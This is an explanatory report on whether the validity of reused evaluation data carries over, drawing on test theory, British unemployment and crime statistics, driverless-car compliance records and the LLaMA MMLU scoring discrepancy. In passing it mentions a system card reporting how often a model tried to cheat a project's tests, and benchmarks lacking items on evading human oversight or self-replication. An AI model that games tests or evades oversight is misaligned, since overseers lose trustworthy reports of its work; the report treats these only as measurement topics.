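# Re-analysing published AI evaluation results: does the validity of secondary data carry over?

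## Secondary data and the claim that its validity is already established

Secondary data are data that someone uses without having collected them, usually to answer a different question from the collector's. With primary data, the same investigator asks the question and gathers the answers. The standard example of secondary data is a census, which a government takes to help it run the country and a historian uses decades later to study migration. Social scientists also use tax records, hospital files, school registers and surveys that other academics ran. This saves money, and sometimes there is no alternative, since nobody can now run a new survey in 1950. Smith (2008) compares the available definitions and doubts that anyone can always draw a neat line between primary and secondary data. A researcher who returns to their own old survey with a new question seems to fall between the two.

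AI research now has a large stock of secondary data. Testing a leading model properly is expensive and sometimes requires access that only the developer has, so outside researchers, here called reusers, often analyse evaluation results that someone else produced. Every reuser has to decide how much of the original testing to take on trust. A convenient choice is to trust nearly all of it, on the view that secondary data come with established validity and reliability, which the reuser need not re-examine. This report calls that view the reuse assumption.

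### The records and the vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a rule for scoring answers. An item is one question or task. In an imaginary benchmark of 500 software bugs, each bug is an item, and the rule might be that a fix counts if the project's own tests pass afterwards. The harness is the software that gives each item to the model, extracts its answer and scores it. If the model is to work as an agent, opening files and running commands instead of replying once, it also needs a scaffold, which is the tools, prompts and control loop around it. A run is one attempt by a model at one item. Whoever conducts the test also decides how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, through better prompts, more attempts or a bigger computing budget. This effort is called elicitation.

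Outsiders can get three kinds of record from a test like this. The most common is the benchmark score, such as a leaderboard entry that gives Model A 70 per cent and Model B 65. An evaluation log is much more detailed, with the outcome and settings of each run and sometimes the full transcript. It might show that Model A failed to fix bug 212 after forty minutes of editing the wrong file. A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, is published with a model to report the developer's capability and safety tests. It might give the same 70 per cent in the middle of a paragraph, next to a sentence on how often the model tried to cheat the project's tests.

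People read the score on those 500 bugs as a sign of coding ability, which is then the construct, the quality that the benchmark's makers want to measure. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score for a given use. Reliability is narrower. It is the degree to which repeating a measurement under the same conditions gives the same result. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second round of 500 runs might give a different score, such as 67 per cent. A highly reliable score can still be a bad measure of coding ability. If the harness discards every fix that arrives in an unexpected format, a model that habitually uses such a format will get a similarly low score each time.

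Contamination is the leaking of test items into a model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce a fix it has already seen, which raises its score without any gain in coding ability. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes the same problem in human testing, where some examinees already know the passage in a reading test well, and calls it construct-irrelevant easiness. The opposite, construct-irrelevant difficulty, occurs when a history exam demands so much reading that poor readers lose marks even if they know the history. A fussy harness likewise lowers a model's score for reasons unrelated to its coding ability. The other main threat Messick identifies is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of what it should cover. As an AI example, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that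 found none on evading human oversight or on self-replication.

### Where the assumption comes from

Wikipedia's article on secondary data describes their validity and reliability as generally "pre-established", so that a researcher who reuses them does not have to check either again. The sentence has no citation, and the word "validity" links to the entry on validity in logic, which is about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not about measurement. The article later warns that secondary data may be out of date or inaccurate, and may not cover the people a later researcher wants to study.

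Textbooks that contradict the claim are easier to find than textbooks that repeat it. DeCarlo (2018), in *Secondary data analysis*, a chapter of an open textbook for social work students, tells reusers to evaluate the original collection procedures wherever they can and to treat undocumented data with caution. A collector who spots a mistake can fix it, whereas a reuser may never learn that it exists. DeCarlo also shows how a variable that seems to match a reuser's question can measure something else. Suppose a student wants to know whether depression goes with low income, and finds a survey that covers both. If depression was a side issue for the original team, they may have asked only whether the respondent had ever received a diagnosis of major depressive disorder. The answers don't distinguish mild from severe cases, and they include people who recovered years ago. Although the answers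 were collected correctly, they don't measure what the student wants to study.

A social science methods textbook from Macmillan Learning also warns that secondary data often only approximate what the investigator needs, and may come with too little information to judge bias or validity. An online methods text from Quality Research International adds that the people who collect data and those who reuse it can define basic concepts differently, and that some published statistics may be unreliable. Methodologists have turned these worries into practical checklists, and people who reuse government records have the longest experience with them.

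The claim that the validity of secondary data is already established has weak support in print, but people act on it. Writing about the assessment of doctors in training in *Digital Evidence*, Krumm, Chahine and colleagues (2024) complain that the phrase "this instrument is validated" often stands in for everything that has to go right when people collect data and act on them. They also observe that assessors take the statistical properties of standardised multiple-choice exams for granted. The habit is also familiar among people who reuse published benchmark scores.

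The assumption that secondary data are already valid is most plausible when the reuser relies on the same instrument as the collector, studies the same population, asks the same question, and has reason to think the collector competent. Collecting new data would then be a waste, and the results might well be worse. DeCarlo also points out that primary researchers with more resources can collect data more rigorously than the reuser could. The gap can be large in AI, where a laboratory that can afford ten runs on every item will get a steadier estimate than a graduate student who can afford one.

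All four conditions matter, and in AI any of them can fail unnoticed. The instrument differs if testers used different harnesses or scaffolds, even when the scores share a benchmark's name. The population changes with each new generation of models, especially if the test items were public by the time developers trained it. The purpose may also change, since a leaderboard is meant to rank models, while someone reusing its scores may want to know how fast the whole field is improving. Finally, a developer that tests its own product can be thoroughly competent and still have a commercial interest in the results.

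### What test theory puts in its place

Psychologists and educational researchers argued about validity for most of the twentieth century, and Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, traces how their view of it nearly reversed. Between 1920 and 1950, the usual standard was a single correlation between test scores and some outcome, such as job performance. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". The first professional standards, in 1954, split validity into four types for different kinds of test. A later edition merged two of them, and for a while testers picked whichever type suited their test.

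In 1971, Lee Cronbach summarized the view that replaced this one by writing that researchers validate "not a test, but an interpretation of data arising from a specified procedure". Shepard adds that "procedure" includes how the examinees prepared and how the testers administered the test, as well as the test paper. In AI evaluation, the procedure would include the harness, the scaffold, the elicitation and whatever the model saw in training. If researchers change the scaffold, the existing evidence is about a different procedure from the one they are now using.

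Shepard's best example is the use of readiness tests in American kindergartens to pick out children who should wait a year before starting. Even if the scores predict how well children cope at school, using them to hold a child back requires evidence that low-scoring children who wait do better than they would have done otherwise. The comparative studies that existed found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm. The same scores from the same children can therefore support the interpretation that a child will struggle without supporting the interpretation that the child should wait.

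Messick went furthest in reuniting the separate types of validity in a single concept. He defines validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations people place on scores and the actions they take because of them. A score depends on the items, the people answering and the setting, so researchers need to check each time whether its meaning holds for other test-takers in other settings. For that reason, Messick describes validity as an evolving property, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is "pre-established". His theory also applies beyond exams, because he uses "score" for any summary of observed regularities, including those of objects and institutions, and gives school dropout rates as an example. Success rates computed from a log of agent runs fit that definition.

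The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, apply the theory by dividing responsibility for validity between test developers and users. In the 2014 edition, the developer of a test must state how people should interpret its scores, supply the evidence, and warn against likely misreadings. Anyone who then interprets the scores in a way that nobody has validated must defend that interpretation with a rationale and, "if necessary", new evidence. For example, evidence that a mathematics test works for placing pupils in their next course does not show that it works for judging their teachers. The phrase "if necessary" means that reusers do not always have to collect new evidence, but they do have to explain why the existing evidence is enough.

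Krumm and colleagues describe a case in which hospital records became evidence about resident doctors because the researchers reusing them built an argument connecting the two. Hospitals keep electronic health records to treat patients, and a team led by Schumacher wanted to use them to assess residents. The team first had experts agree, through a structured series of consultations, on which measures the records could supply, and then tested whether those measures distinguished residents by clinical performance.

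### The argument, premise by premise

Laid end to end, the case against the reuse assumption goes like this:

1. A score supports a conclusion only through an interpretation, such as "Model A is the better programmer".
2. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports that interpretation for a particular use.
3. The collector's evidence, if there is any, concerns the collector's own interpretation and use.
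4. The reuser has a different interpretation, a different use or different test-takers.
5. Evidence that supports one interpretation may fail to support another.
6. So the reuser must show that the old evidence covers the new interpretation, or find new evidence.

The third premise needs the words "if there is any" because it is often doubtful that anyone has established the validity of an AI benchmark. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), existing analyses suggest that the validity of most benchmarks remains underdeveloped, and benchmark documentation often leaves the construct implicit. Researchers have begun to test what benchmarks measure, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does for fifty-six of them, but a reuser who picks a benchmark at random should not expect much established validity to carry over.

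A defender of the assumption will dispute the fourth premise, which contradicts the charitable version. If nothing relevant has changed, the reuser can indeed rely on whatever evidence the collector had. But the reuser can know that nothing has changed only by examining the instrument, the population and the question, an examination that is unnecessary under the reuse assumption. The charitable version may be a reasonable conclusion after that examination, but it doesn't justify skipping it.

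The fifth premise is qualified with "may", and a respectable literature examines when validity evidence does carry over to a new setting. Employers who used the same test for similar jobs once found that its correlation with job performance varied a good deal from place to place, and many concluded that each employer needed a separate validation study. Later meta-analyses, which pool many studies, showed that in some domains much of the variation came from small samples and other statistical artefacts. The *Standards* therefore accept that, where the pooled studies are numerous, consistent and close to the new situation, a small local study may add little or even mislead. This is the best support test theory gives the reuse assumption, but it depends on a large archive of studies comparing test scores with real performance. AI evaluation seems far from having one; *Measurement Without Validity*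 describes benchmark success and value in deployment as systematically disconnected.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Michael Kane's argument-based account of validity to machine learning, shows most clearly what the sixth step would involve. The researcher first states the intended inference and the conditions under which it holds, so that the score and the conditions together imply the conclusion, and then gives evidence for the conditions. Suppose a company reads that Model A beat Model B by 70 per cent to 65 and infers that A will fix more of the company's own bugs. The inference holds only if the two models had comparable scaffolds, the gap exceeds the noise between runs, neither model had seen the items, and the benchmark's 500 bugs resemble the company's. Any doubt about one of these conditions is also a doubt about the conclusion. Listing the conditions makes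 the reuser's job look manageable, and also makes it fairly obvious that the 70 per cent score provides very little of the evidence needed.

### Two dissents

Denny Borsboom, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, thinks Cronbach's successors were wrong to apply the term "validity" to interpretations of test scores instead of to tests. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, argues that calling the interpretation "IQ-scores measure intelligence" valid is just calling it true, so a separate term is unnecessary. It proposes that test X is valid for measuring attribute Y if and only if its scores measure Y. According to *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), this requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard, a thermometer is valid for measuring temperature no matter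 who reads it.

Borsboom and four co-authors argue the point in *The end of construct validity* (2009) with the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. Chemists interpreted some measurements as amounts of phlogiston. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, those interpretations were valid in the seventeenth century and became invalid when the theory collapsed. Borsboom and his co-authors find this absurd, because the measurements never measured phlogiston.

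On this view, half of the reuse assumption would hold, because a test can be valid before anyone reuses its results. If the 500 bugs measure coding ability, they did so before the reuser arrived, and a new question does not change that. The reuser still has to check, however, because Borsboom and colleagues distinguish validity from validation, just as one distinguishes truth from verification. A test's validity does not depend on whether anyone has demonstrated it or how many people trust the test. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, admit that finding out whether a test is valid is not easy and that testers often cannot be sure.

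A test that meets the causal condition for people may not meet it for language models. Among human candidates, differences in legal knowledge may well cause most of the differences in scores on a law exam. Among language models taking the same exam, the differences may come mainly from something else, such as how many past papers each developer's training data contained. So even someone who treats validity as a property of the test would have to check whether the condition holds for models.

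What counts as measurement is also unsettled, and *Validity and Truth* gives three answers. Fundamental measurement theory requires numbers to preserve the observed relations among the things measured. IQ scores do not meet this requirement, because two people with different patterns of right and wrong answers can get the same total. Likewise, two models that score 70 per cent may have fixed different bugs. Classical test theory can be so lenient that saying a test measures something becomes empty. It defines a true score as the expected score on that same test, so every test measures its own true score perfectly. A benchmark of 500 bugs then measures how well models do on those 500 bugs. Latent variable theory is the most useful of the three here. It includes item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. In the simplest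 case, expected scores must rise with the underlying attribute and depend on nothing else. Contamination breaks the second requirement, because if two models are equally able, the one that has seen the items will score higher.

Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, accepts that validity concerns interpretations, but objects that Messick and the *Standards* use the word to cover both what the scores mean and whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Good evidence on one cannot make up for poor evidence on the other. Proof that a biology exam matches the biology syllabus does not show that a school should withhold diplomas from those who fail it, and if that rule happened to keep more pupils in school, this would not show that the exam measured biology.

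Cizek separates what a score means from what it is used for. If the collector has shown what a score means and the reuser keeps that meaning, the reuser has to defend only the new purpose. For example, a regulator might use a well-supported measure of hacking skill to decide which models need extra security. Most re-analyses, however, give the scores a new meaning, which Cizek says needs its own validation. This happens when someone combines scores from forty models into a trend line, or compares one company's figure for harmful answers with another's. Cizek also says theorists agree that validation is never a one-time activity, and that a change in the intended test population can alter the original judgement of validity.

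### The questions for each case

None of these theorists would let a reuser skip the examination, but all allow that the data may well pass it. The result depends on the record and on what the reuser wants from it. For each re-analysis, the reuser therefore has to ask why the collector gathered the data, what the re-analysis assumes about them, explicitly or not, which of those assumptions somebody checked and how, and what the checks found. If nobody checked an assumption, the reuser should record it as "unknown". An untested assumption can still be true, as Borsboom's distinction between validity and validation implies, so a re-analysis that rests on one may have reached the right answer by luck.

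## Government records reused as statistics

Governments reused their own records as statistics long before anyone tested a language model, so the reuse assumption should hold up well here. Statisticians call these records administrative data. *Administrative data (part 1)*, guidance from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates official statistics, defines them as a by-product of systems that exist mainly to run an operation, such as a hospital or a benefits office. The records cost little to obtain, arrive often, and cover small areas that a survey barely reaches. British statisticians have also publicly explained for decades why some of these records misled people.

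### Counting the unemployed by counting claims

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the unemployment figure in British headlines was a monthly count of people claiming unemployment benefits. Benefit offices kept records to pay claimants, and statisticians took the totals from them. This produced figures quickly and in fine local detail. But Labour Market Trends (1995), the government's journal of employment statistics, explains that the count's coverage depended on who was eligible to claim and who chose to. A woman who lost her job and did not qualify for benefits could look for work every day and not be counted.

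The largest break came in October 1982. Until then, officials had counted people who registered for work at Jobcentres. The government made registration voluntary to save money, which left that record incomplete, so officials began to count benefit claimants instead. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, the switch lowered the count by 190,000 on average. It removed 135,000 people who had registered without claiming and added 23,000 severely disabled people. Computers and more up-to-date records removed another 78,000. Only this last part corrected an error, and the rest came from counting a different group.

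Government statisticians eventually accepted that nine changes had significantly altered the coverage of the count. The table gives their estimates from *Labour Market Trends*.

| Date | What changed | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Claimants sign on every two weeks instead of every week | +20,000 |
| November 1981 | Men over 60 on long-term benefit no longer have to sign on | −37,000 |
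| October 1982 | Officials count claimants instead of Jobcentre registrants | −190,000 |
| April–August 1983 | More men aged 60 and over no longer have to sign on | −162,000 |
| July 1985 | Officials reconcile two sets of Northern Ireland records | −5,000 |
| March 1986 | Officials compile the figures two weeks later, to drop people who have stopped claiming | −50,000 |
| September 1988 | Under-18s lose their entitlement | −90,000 |
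| July 1989 | Redundant mineworkers no longer have to sign on | −15,500 |
| February 1994 | Northern Ireland joins the national computer system | −1,500 |

Eight of the nine changes lowered the figure. Their estimated effects add up to a little over half a million people, but this sum is rough because the estimates refer to different dates. Some of the changes arguably improved the count. Officials argued that most of the older men already thought of themselves as retired; if so, the earlier figures had been too high. Even so, a man of 61 could leave the count in the summer of 1983 without any change in his working life, and the raw series would have shown a fall in unemployment.

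The statisticians dealt with the breaks by revising earlier figures. Suppose a new rule takes 100 people off the count, of whom 70 are still jobless and 30 have found work because of the change. The statisticians called the 100 the "count effect" and the 70 the "discontinuity effect", and they adjusted earlier months only for the 70. This gave a consistent national series back to 1971 and a regional one back to 1974. Critics instead wanted an estimate of how many people would be claiming at the time under the 1979 rules. Officials refused because, according to an answer in Hansard (1996), this would require "unwarranted speculation about the behaviour of individuals".

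That was a reasonable choice for studying change, because the adjusted series can show whether claimant unemployment rose between 1979 and 1995. But its level in every year depends on the latest benefit rules, so it can't show how many people lacked work. The correction also didn't cover small areas, so a researcher comparing two parliamentary constituencies had to use figures that still contained the breaks.

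The adjustments were also disputed. The Unemployment Unit, a research group with trade union funding, listed 31 changes, while officials accepted nine. The sharpest disagreement was over 1986, when the government introduced interviews for the long-term unemployed and stricter tests of whether new claimants were available for work. The Unit estimated that these measures took 200,000 to 300,000 people off the count. Radical Statistics, a group of statisticians critical of official figures, put the effect of the stricter test alone at 95,000 after one year and 120,000 after two. The department made no adjustment, on the grounds that the rules for paying benefit had not changed and anyone available for work would still qualify. Benefit records could hardly settle the matter, since they don't show whether a person who stops claiming has found a job or given up.

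By 1994 the public distrusted the unemployment figures, and adjusting them could not restore that trust. In an interview for *Statistics chief says jobs count is not believed* (Waterhouse, 1994), Bill McLennan, then head of the Government Statistical Service, said the numbers were "published correctly" but that "nobody believes" them. He wanted monthly figures from the Labour Force Survey, which asks a sample of people whether they are without a job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and could start within a fortnight. Its definition of unemployment does not depend on benefit rules.

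In a Commons exchange in Hansard (1995), the employment minister Phillip Oppenheim replied that the survey figure was 2.4 million, almost identical to the count. This is decent evidence for the total in that year, but less so for figures on particular groups, because the two measures included different people. The survey included jobless people who could not or did not claim benefit, while the count included some who were legitimately claiming on top of a small part-time wage. The totals nearly matched because these two groups happened to be of similar size. A study of women's unemployment based on the count would have been badly wrong because, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Administrative data (part 2)* notes, the eligibility rules in effect excluded many women.

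The regulator concluded that the repeated changes caused "a serious loss of confidence in the whole of the statistical system". In April 1998 the statistics office changed how it presented the monthly figures, partly, according to Hansard (1998), to improve public confidence. The UK Government's later white paper on official statistics still cited the unemployment figures of the 1980s among its reasons for reform.

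More recently, a new benefit has raised the count instead. Universal Credit, which Britain began to introduce in 2013, requires some people with very low earnings to look for better-paid work, and the count includes them. *Alternative Claimant Count statistics January 2013 to May 2022* explains that this increase occurs "irrespective of how the economy performs". It again revises the past figures, by modelling what the count would have been if Universal Credit had been fully in place from the start.

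### Crime as the police record it

Changes to the benefit rules were public, and the clerks who applied the rules had no obvious reason to misstate the total. Police-recorded crime figures are harder to reuse because the people who record the crimes may have an interest in what the figures show.

A crime enters the record only if someone reports or discovers it, an officer writes it down, and it fits an official category. People often do not report internet fraud, or teenagers stealing each other's phones. Research by an insurer suggested that householders were not reporting crimes because online crime maps might lower the value of their homes. Police priorities also affect how much crime is recorded. *Using Administrative Data* (2014), the National Statistician's Office's guidance for government statisticians, gives the example of a force that concentrates on one offence, finds more offenders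 and records more crime, although the amount of crime may be the same. Performance targets, by contrast, tempt police to leave crimes out.

In 2014, police-recorded crime statistics for England and Wales lost their designation as National Statistics, the official mark of quality. Researchers could still compare them with the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks members of the public about crimes against them. The two sources sometimes show trends in opposite directions, partly because they define crimes and victims differently. The regulator asks readers to imagine having only the police figures. People who reuse a single AI developer's test results often have no second source to compare them with.

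The damage misreporting does depends on how the records are used. The National Statistician's Office points out that misreporting can be widespread and still barely affect a national total. But if a hospital has promised that no patient will wait longer than a set time, a few false entries are enough to make the published result wrong.

### What methodologists ask of a reuser

The statistician David Hand, in *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data* (2018), calls administrative data "data exhaust", meaning what is left over after an organisation has used the data to do its work. He holds that the quality of a data set depends on its use, which is close to what the validity theorists hold about test scores. He also quotes the UK Statistics Authority's surprise at how many producers of official statistics assumed that such data "can be relied upon with little challenge".

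The case for reusing government records as statistics rests partly on the idea that an organisation needs accurate records to function. Hand gives a counterexample from supermarkets, where customers at self-checkouts have passed off avocados and other expensive vegetables as carrots. One supermarket appeared to have sold more carrots than it had in stock. Other items are recorded poorly because the organisation doesn't need them. In a project to predict which borrowers would default, home ownership was a useful variable, but staff didn't need it to process loans and at first recorded it for only a small share of customers.

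Hand also argues that a complete set of records can still have a sampling problem. A bank may hold a record of every repayment on every loan it has made, but it lent only to people it thought would repay. A model built on those records can seriously misjudge the kind of applicants the bank used to reject. One mail-order firm solved this by accepting a small number of poor risks to see how they behaved. An outsider who analyses the records later usually cannot do this.

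The official guidance divides responsibility much as the testing *Standards* do. The supplier is responsible for whether the data serve its own purpose, and the statistician for whether they are good enough for the statistics. The National Statistician's Office advises statisticians to visit the people who enter the data, look for targets or payments that reward false entries, and compare the result with another source. If there are several versions of the data, they should use the one the supplier has most reason to keep accurate. In early 2014 the regulator also told producers to publish a map of the process from first entry to final figure, and to estimate the size of known errors or at least reason about their direction. The effort should be proportionate to what depends on the statistics.

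Health researchers have had many of the same problems. Emerson, McLinden and colleagues draw on records from British Columbia in *Secondary use of routinely collected administrative health data for epidemiologic research*. These records exist mainly so that the province can pay for care. Published papers have described one of the province's databases as covering doctors' outpatient work, although it also includes nurse practitioners, laboratories and hospital care. The billing system strips decimal points from diagnosis codes and sometimes adds a zero at the front, so 250, the code for diabetes, can be confused with 0250, the code for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. In the United States, the number of diagnoses a hospital record could hold rose from 9 to 25 in 2011, and patients then appeared to have more illnesses at once.

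A reuser can get most of this advice into six checks:

1. Original purpose: why did someone keep the record, and did anyone gain from a particular figure?
2. Definitions: does the recorded category match the one in the new question, as "claimant" only partly matches "unemployed"?
3. Coverage: which people or events could never have entered the record?
4. Changes over time: did the rules, forms or software change during the period, and has anyone measured the effect?
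5. Missing data: what is absent, and what did the collector do with incomplete entries? Hand always asks this, and often learns that someone has quietly deleted them.
6. Documentation: can a stranger trace the figure back to the events behind it, and is there someone to ask?

The national claimant series does well on the fourth and sixth checks, because officials published the changes and their reasoning, but badly on the second and third. It is therefore suitable for tracking claimant trends but not for estimating the number of people without work, a difference that a single grade for the whole data set would hide.

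### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

A data set can pass all six checks and still produce a false result if the reuser chooses the analysis for the result it gives. In most primary research the question comes before the data, but with administrative records, as Emerson and colleagues point out, the data already exist when the researcher forms the question. A researcher who can also see the values may try several analyses and report the one they like, perhaps without noticing.

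An analyst using the claimant count can choose raw or adjusted figures, start before or after October 1982, and accept the official list of changes or the Unemployment Unit's. They can also choose the denominator. In 1986 the government began to divide the number of claimants by a larger workforce figure, which Radical Statistics estimated cut the unemployment rate by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Each choice is defensible, but together they can produce quite different accounts of the same decade. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

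The usual remedy is preregistration. Before the analysis, the researcher files a dated plan in a public registry, stating the question, the variables, the cases to exclude, the statistical test and the result that would count against the hypothesis. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper. The researcher may still explore the data, but has to label those results as exploratory.

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. With secondary data, a registry can prove when a plan was written but not what its author had already seen. For example, anyone who proposed in 1995 to test whether British unemployment rose in the early 1980s would already have known the answer. Some precautions partly solve this problem. A data archive can withhold the records until the plan is public, or release one part for exploration and keep the rest for the test. Researchers can write the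 analysis code on a scrambled copy of the data. If new records keep arriving, they can register a prediction about next year's. At the least, they can declare what they already know and report the results under every reasonable set of analysis choices instead of one.

Preregistration is also hard to apply to messy records. A researcher may discover halfway through that a code changed meaning in 2001 and have to depart from the plan, ideally explaining why. Preregistration does not correct a poor measure either. Someone could preregister a study of unemployment among women using the claimant count, follow the plan exactly and still get the wrong answer.

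### Are these faults of all data?

Sociologists who reuse old surveys sometimes reply that these problems are not unique to secondary data, since primary researchers also write bad questions, lose answers and choose flattering analyses. Hand partly agrees. He asks only that statisticians treat administrative data as critically as any other data, and he suspects that the elegance of sampling theory has distracted survey researchers from errors it does not cover.

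Outsiders who reuse data have less invested in the original conclusion, and they have even caught faults that the collectors missed. Sherif, in *Evaluating Preexisting Qualitative Research Data for Secondary Analysis*, recalls that Frederick Mosteller and Daniel Moynihan re-analysed a famous 1966 study of equal opportunity in American schools and found problems in its sampling and measurements.

The reply is right about the kinds of fault, but it does not support the reuse assumption, because if all data need checking, so do secondary data. It also understates the disadvantage DeCarlo describes, that a reuser may never learn of a mistake the collector could have fixed. Reusers of administrative data may also never learn that the rules have changed. The National Statistician's Office warns that a change to an operational system can appear in the published series as an unexplained movement.

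### Compliance records from deployed AI

Companies that operate AI systems now produce administrative data too. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the case of driverless cars to examine when the records a company keeps for a regulator can also serve as evidence of how well its system performs.

California had companies report their test mileage and each "disengagement", when the automated system stopped driving or a human took over. Disengagements per mile are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because each company chose its own cars, routes and testing strategy, and the reports left out simulations and private roads. A company that tested on empty suburban streets could easily look safer than one that tested in the middle of San Francisco. The state describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as a comparison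 between them. A federal scheme collects crash reports, some of them unverified or duplicated, but not the mileage needed to turn them into rates. A company with five crashes may be more dangerous than one with ten if it drove a tenth as far.

Lin and colleagues sort these problems into five mismatches. The recorded event may not represent the quality being evaluated (construct). The systems may have had unequal opportunities to fail (exposure) or worked under different conditions (domain). Companies may detect and classify events differently (capture), and the company that controls the evidence may have a stake in the result (governance). Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator states the claim, then specifies what the data must satisfy on each of the five points to count as evidence for it.

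Most of this matches the six checks, but the unemployment case did not bring out the need for exposure data. A count of failures needs a denominator, and often only the operator has it. The best study that Lin and colleagues discuss compares crashes over 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips with benchmarks for human drivers. It was possible because Waymo had detailed mileage data, but Waymo also had an interest in the outcome. Lin and colleagues would keep operators involved and require them to disclose their definitions and methods, with outsiders repeating the analysis where they can. Even 7.14 million miles is too few to demonstrate a difference in the rarest and worst crashes, which takes hundreds of millions of miles.

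Lin and colleagues argue for their proposal but do not test it. They estimate no crash rates, and they leave open how well the contract would transfer from cars to other AI systems. The proposal's most practical advice is for companies to log how often, where and under what conditions a system runs while it is in use, because a later researcher may have no way to recover that information.

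## One model with two scores on the same benchmark

*LLaMA* (2023), the paper Meta published with its LLaMA language models in early 2023, reported that the largest, LLaMA 65B, scored 63.4 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the same model on the same questions for its public leaderboard and got 48.8 per cent. The fullest account of the gap is *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post by the Hugging Face engineers who tracked down the cause. People now quote the two scores as 63.7 and 48.8, but the 63.7 comes from a re-test for that post, not from Meta's paper.

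Meta wanted to show how its model compared with rivals, and Hugging Face wanted to rank open models with the same code. Readers who compared the two scores assumed that the same model and the same benchmark name meant the same measurement. That is about the mildest assumption a person can make when reusing published results, but it was wrong here, and the scores differed by fifteen points.

### How three harnesses scored the same questions

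A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Hugging Face tested eight models with three harnesses. These were the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, which Meta had adapted for its paper; HELM, from Stanford; and the LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. All three put five worked examples before each question.

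The prompts differed slightly. The original code's prompt began with a line naming the subject, followed by the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". HELM added "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's harness also added "Question:", but left out the subject line and put "Choices:" before the options.

The scoring differed more. Suppose the right answer is A, but the model's most likely next token is "Zygote", which is not an option. In this invented example, the model gives "Zygote" a probability of 0.35, A 0.30, B 0.20, and C and D much less.

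- The original code compares only the four letters. A is the likeliest of them, so the model gets the point.
- HELM takes the likeliest token in the model's whole vocabulary. That is "Zygote", so the model gets nothing.
- EleutherAI's harness, in its version of early 2023, compared whole answers, each a letter followed by its text. If the model gives A's wording a probability of 0.4 once it has written "A", and B's wording 0.7 after "B", then A gets 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 and B gets 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14. B wins, and the model again gets nothing.

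In practice the software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which ranks the answers in the same order. The evaluator can also divide the sum by the number of tokens, so that long answers don't score lower merely because they are long.

The table gives Hugging Face's results for five of the eight models, in per cent.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI | EleutherAI minus HELM |
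|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 | −14.9 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 | −12.6 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 | −4.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 | +7.7 |

LLaMA 65B scored well above Falcon 40B under two harnesses and below it under the third. The weakest models, which did little better than guessing under HELM, scored several points higher under EleutherAI's method. Because Hugging Face compared complete harnesses, its results don't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the scoring rule.

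Chance cannot explain the gap. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMLU has 14,042 items. If those items are a random sample from a larger pool of similar questions, the standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For LLaMA 65B under HELM this is √(0.637 × 0.363 / 14,042), or about 0.4 points, and the lower score's standard error is also about 0.4. The difference between two independent scores would then have a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the actual gap is 25 times that. Even this calculation overstates the role of chance, because both harnesses used the same questions and neither method picks answers at random. Both scores are therefore highly reliable, but they come from different procedures, and Cronbach would have asked for separate evidence about each.

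EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began re-running every model on the leaderboard. Anyone who combined scores downloaded before and after the change would have seen LLaMA 65B's score rise sharply, although the model itself had not changed. This break in the data is much like those in Britain's unemployment count.

Hugging Face did not name a correct method. Comparing only the four letters may help weak models too much, because it rules out every other answer. It also requires probabilities that companies selling access to closed models don't always reveal. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticised developers for reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, citing a Google blog post on its Gemini Ultra model.

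### How much newer models still vary

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and harnesses usually read the answer from that text instead of comparing probabilities. This seems to have made scores on simple tests more consistent. Epoch AI, a research group, examined this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Four popular software libraries each word the prompt differently, and their default temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, ranges from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and got average scores between 74 and 80 per cent.

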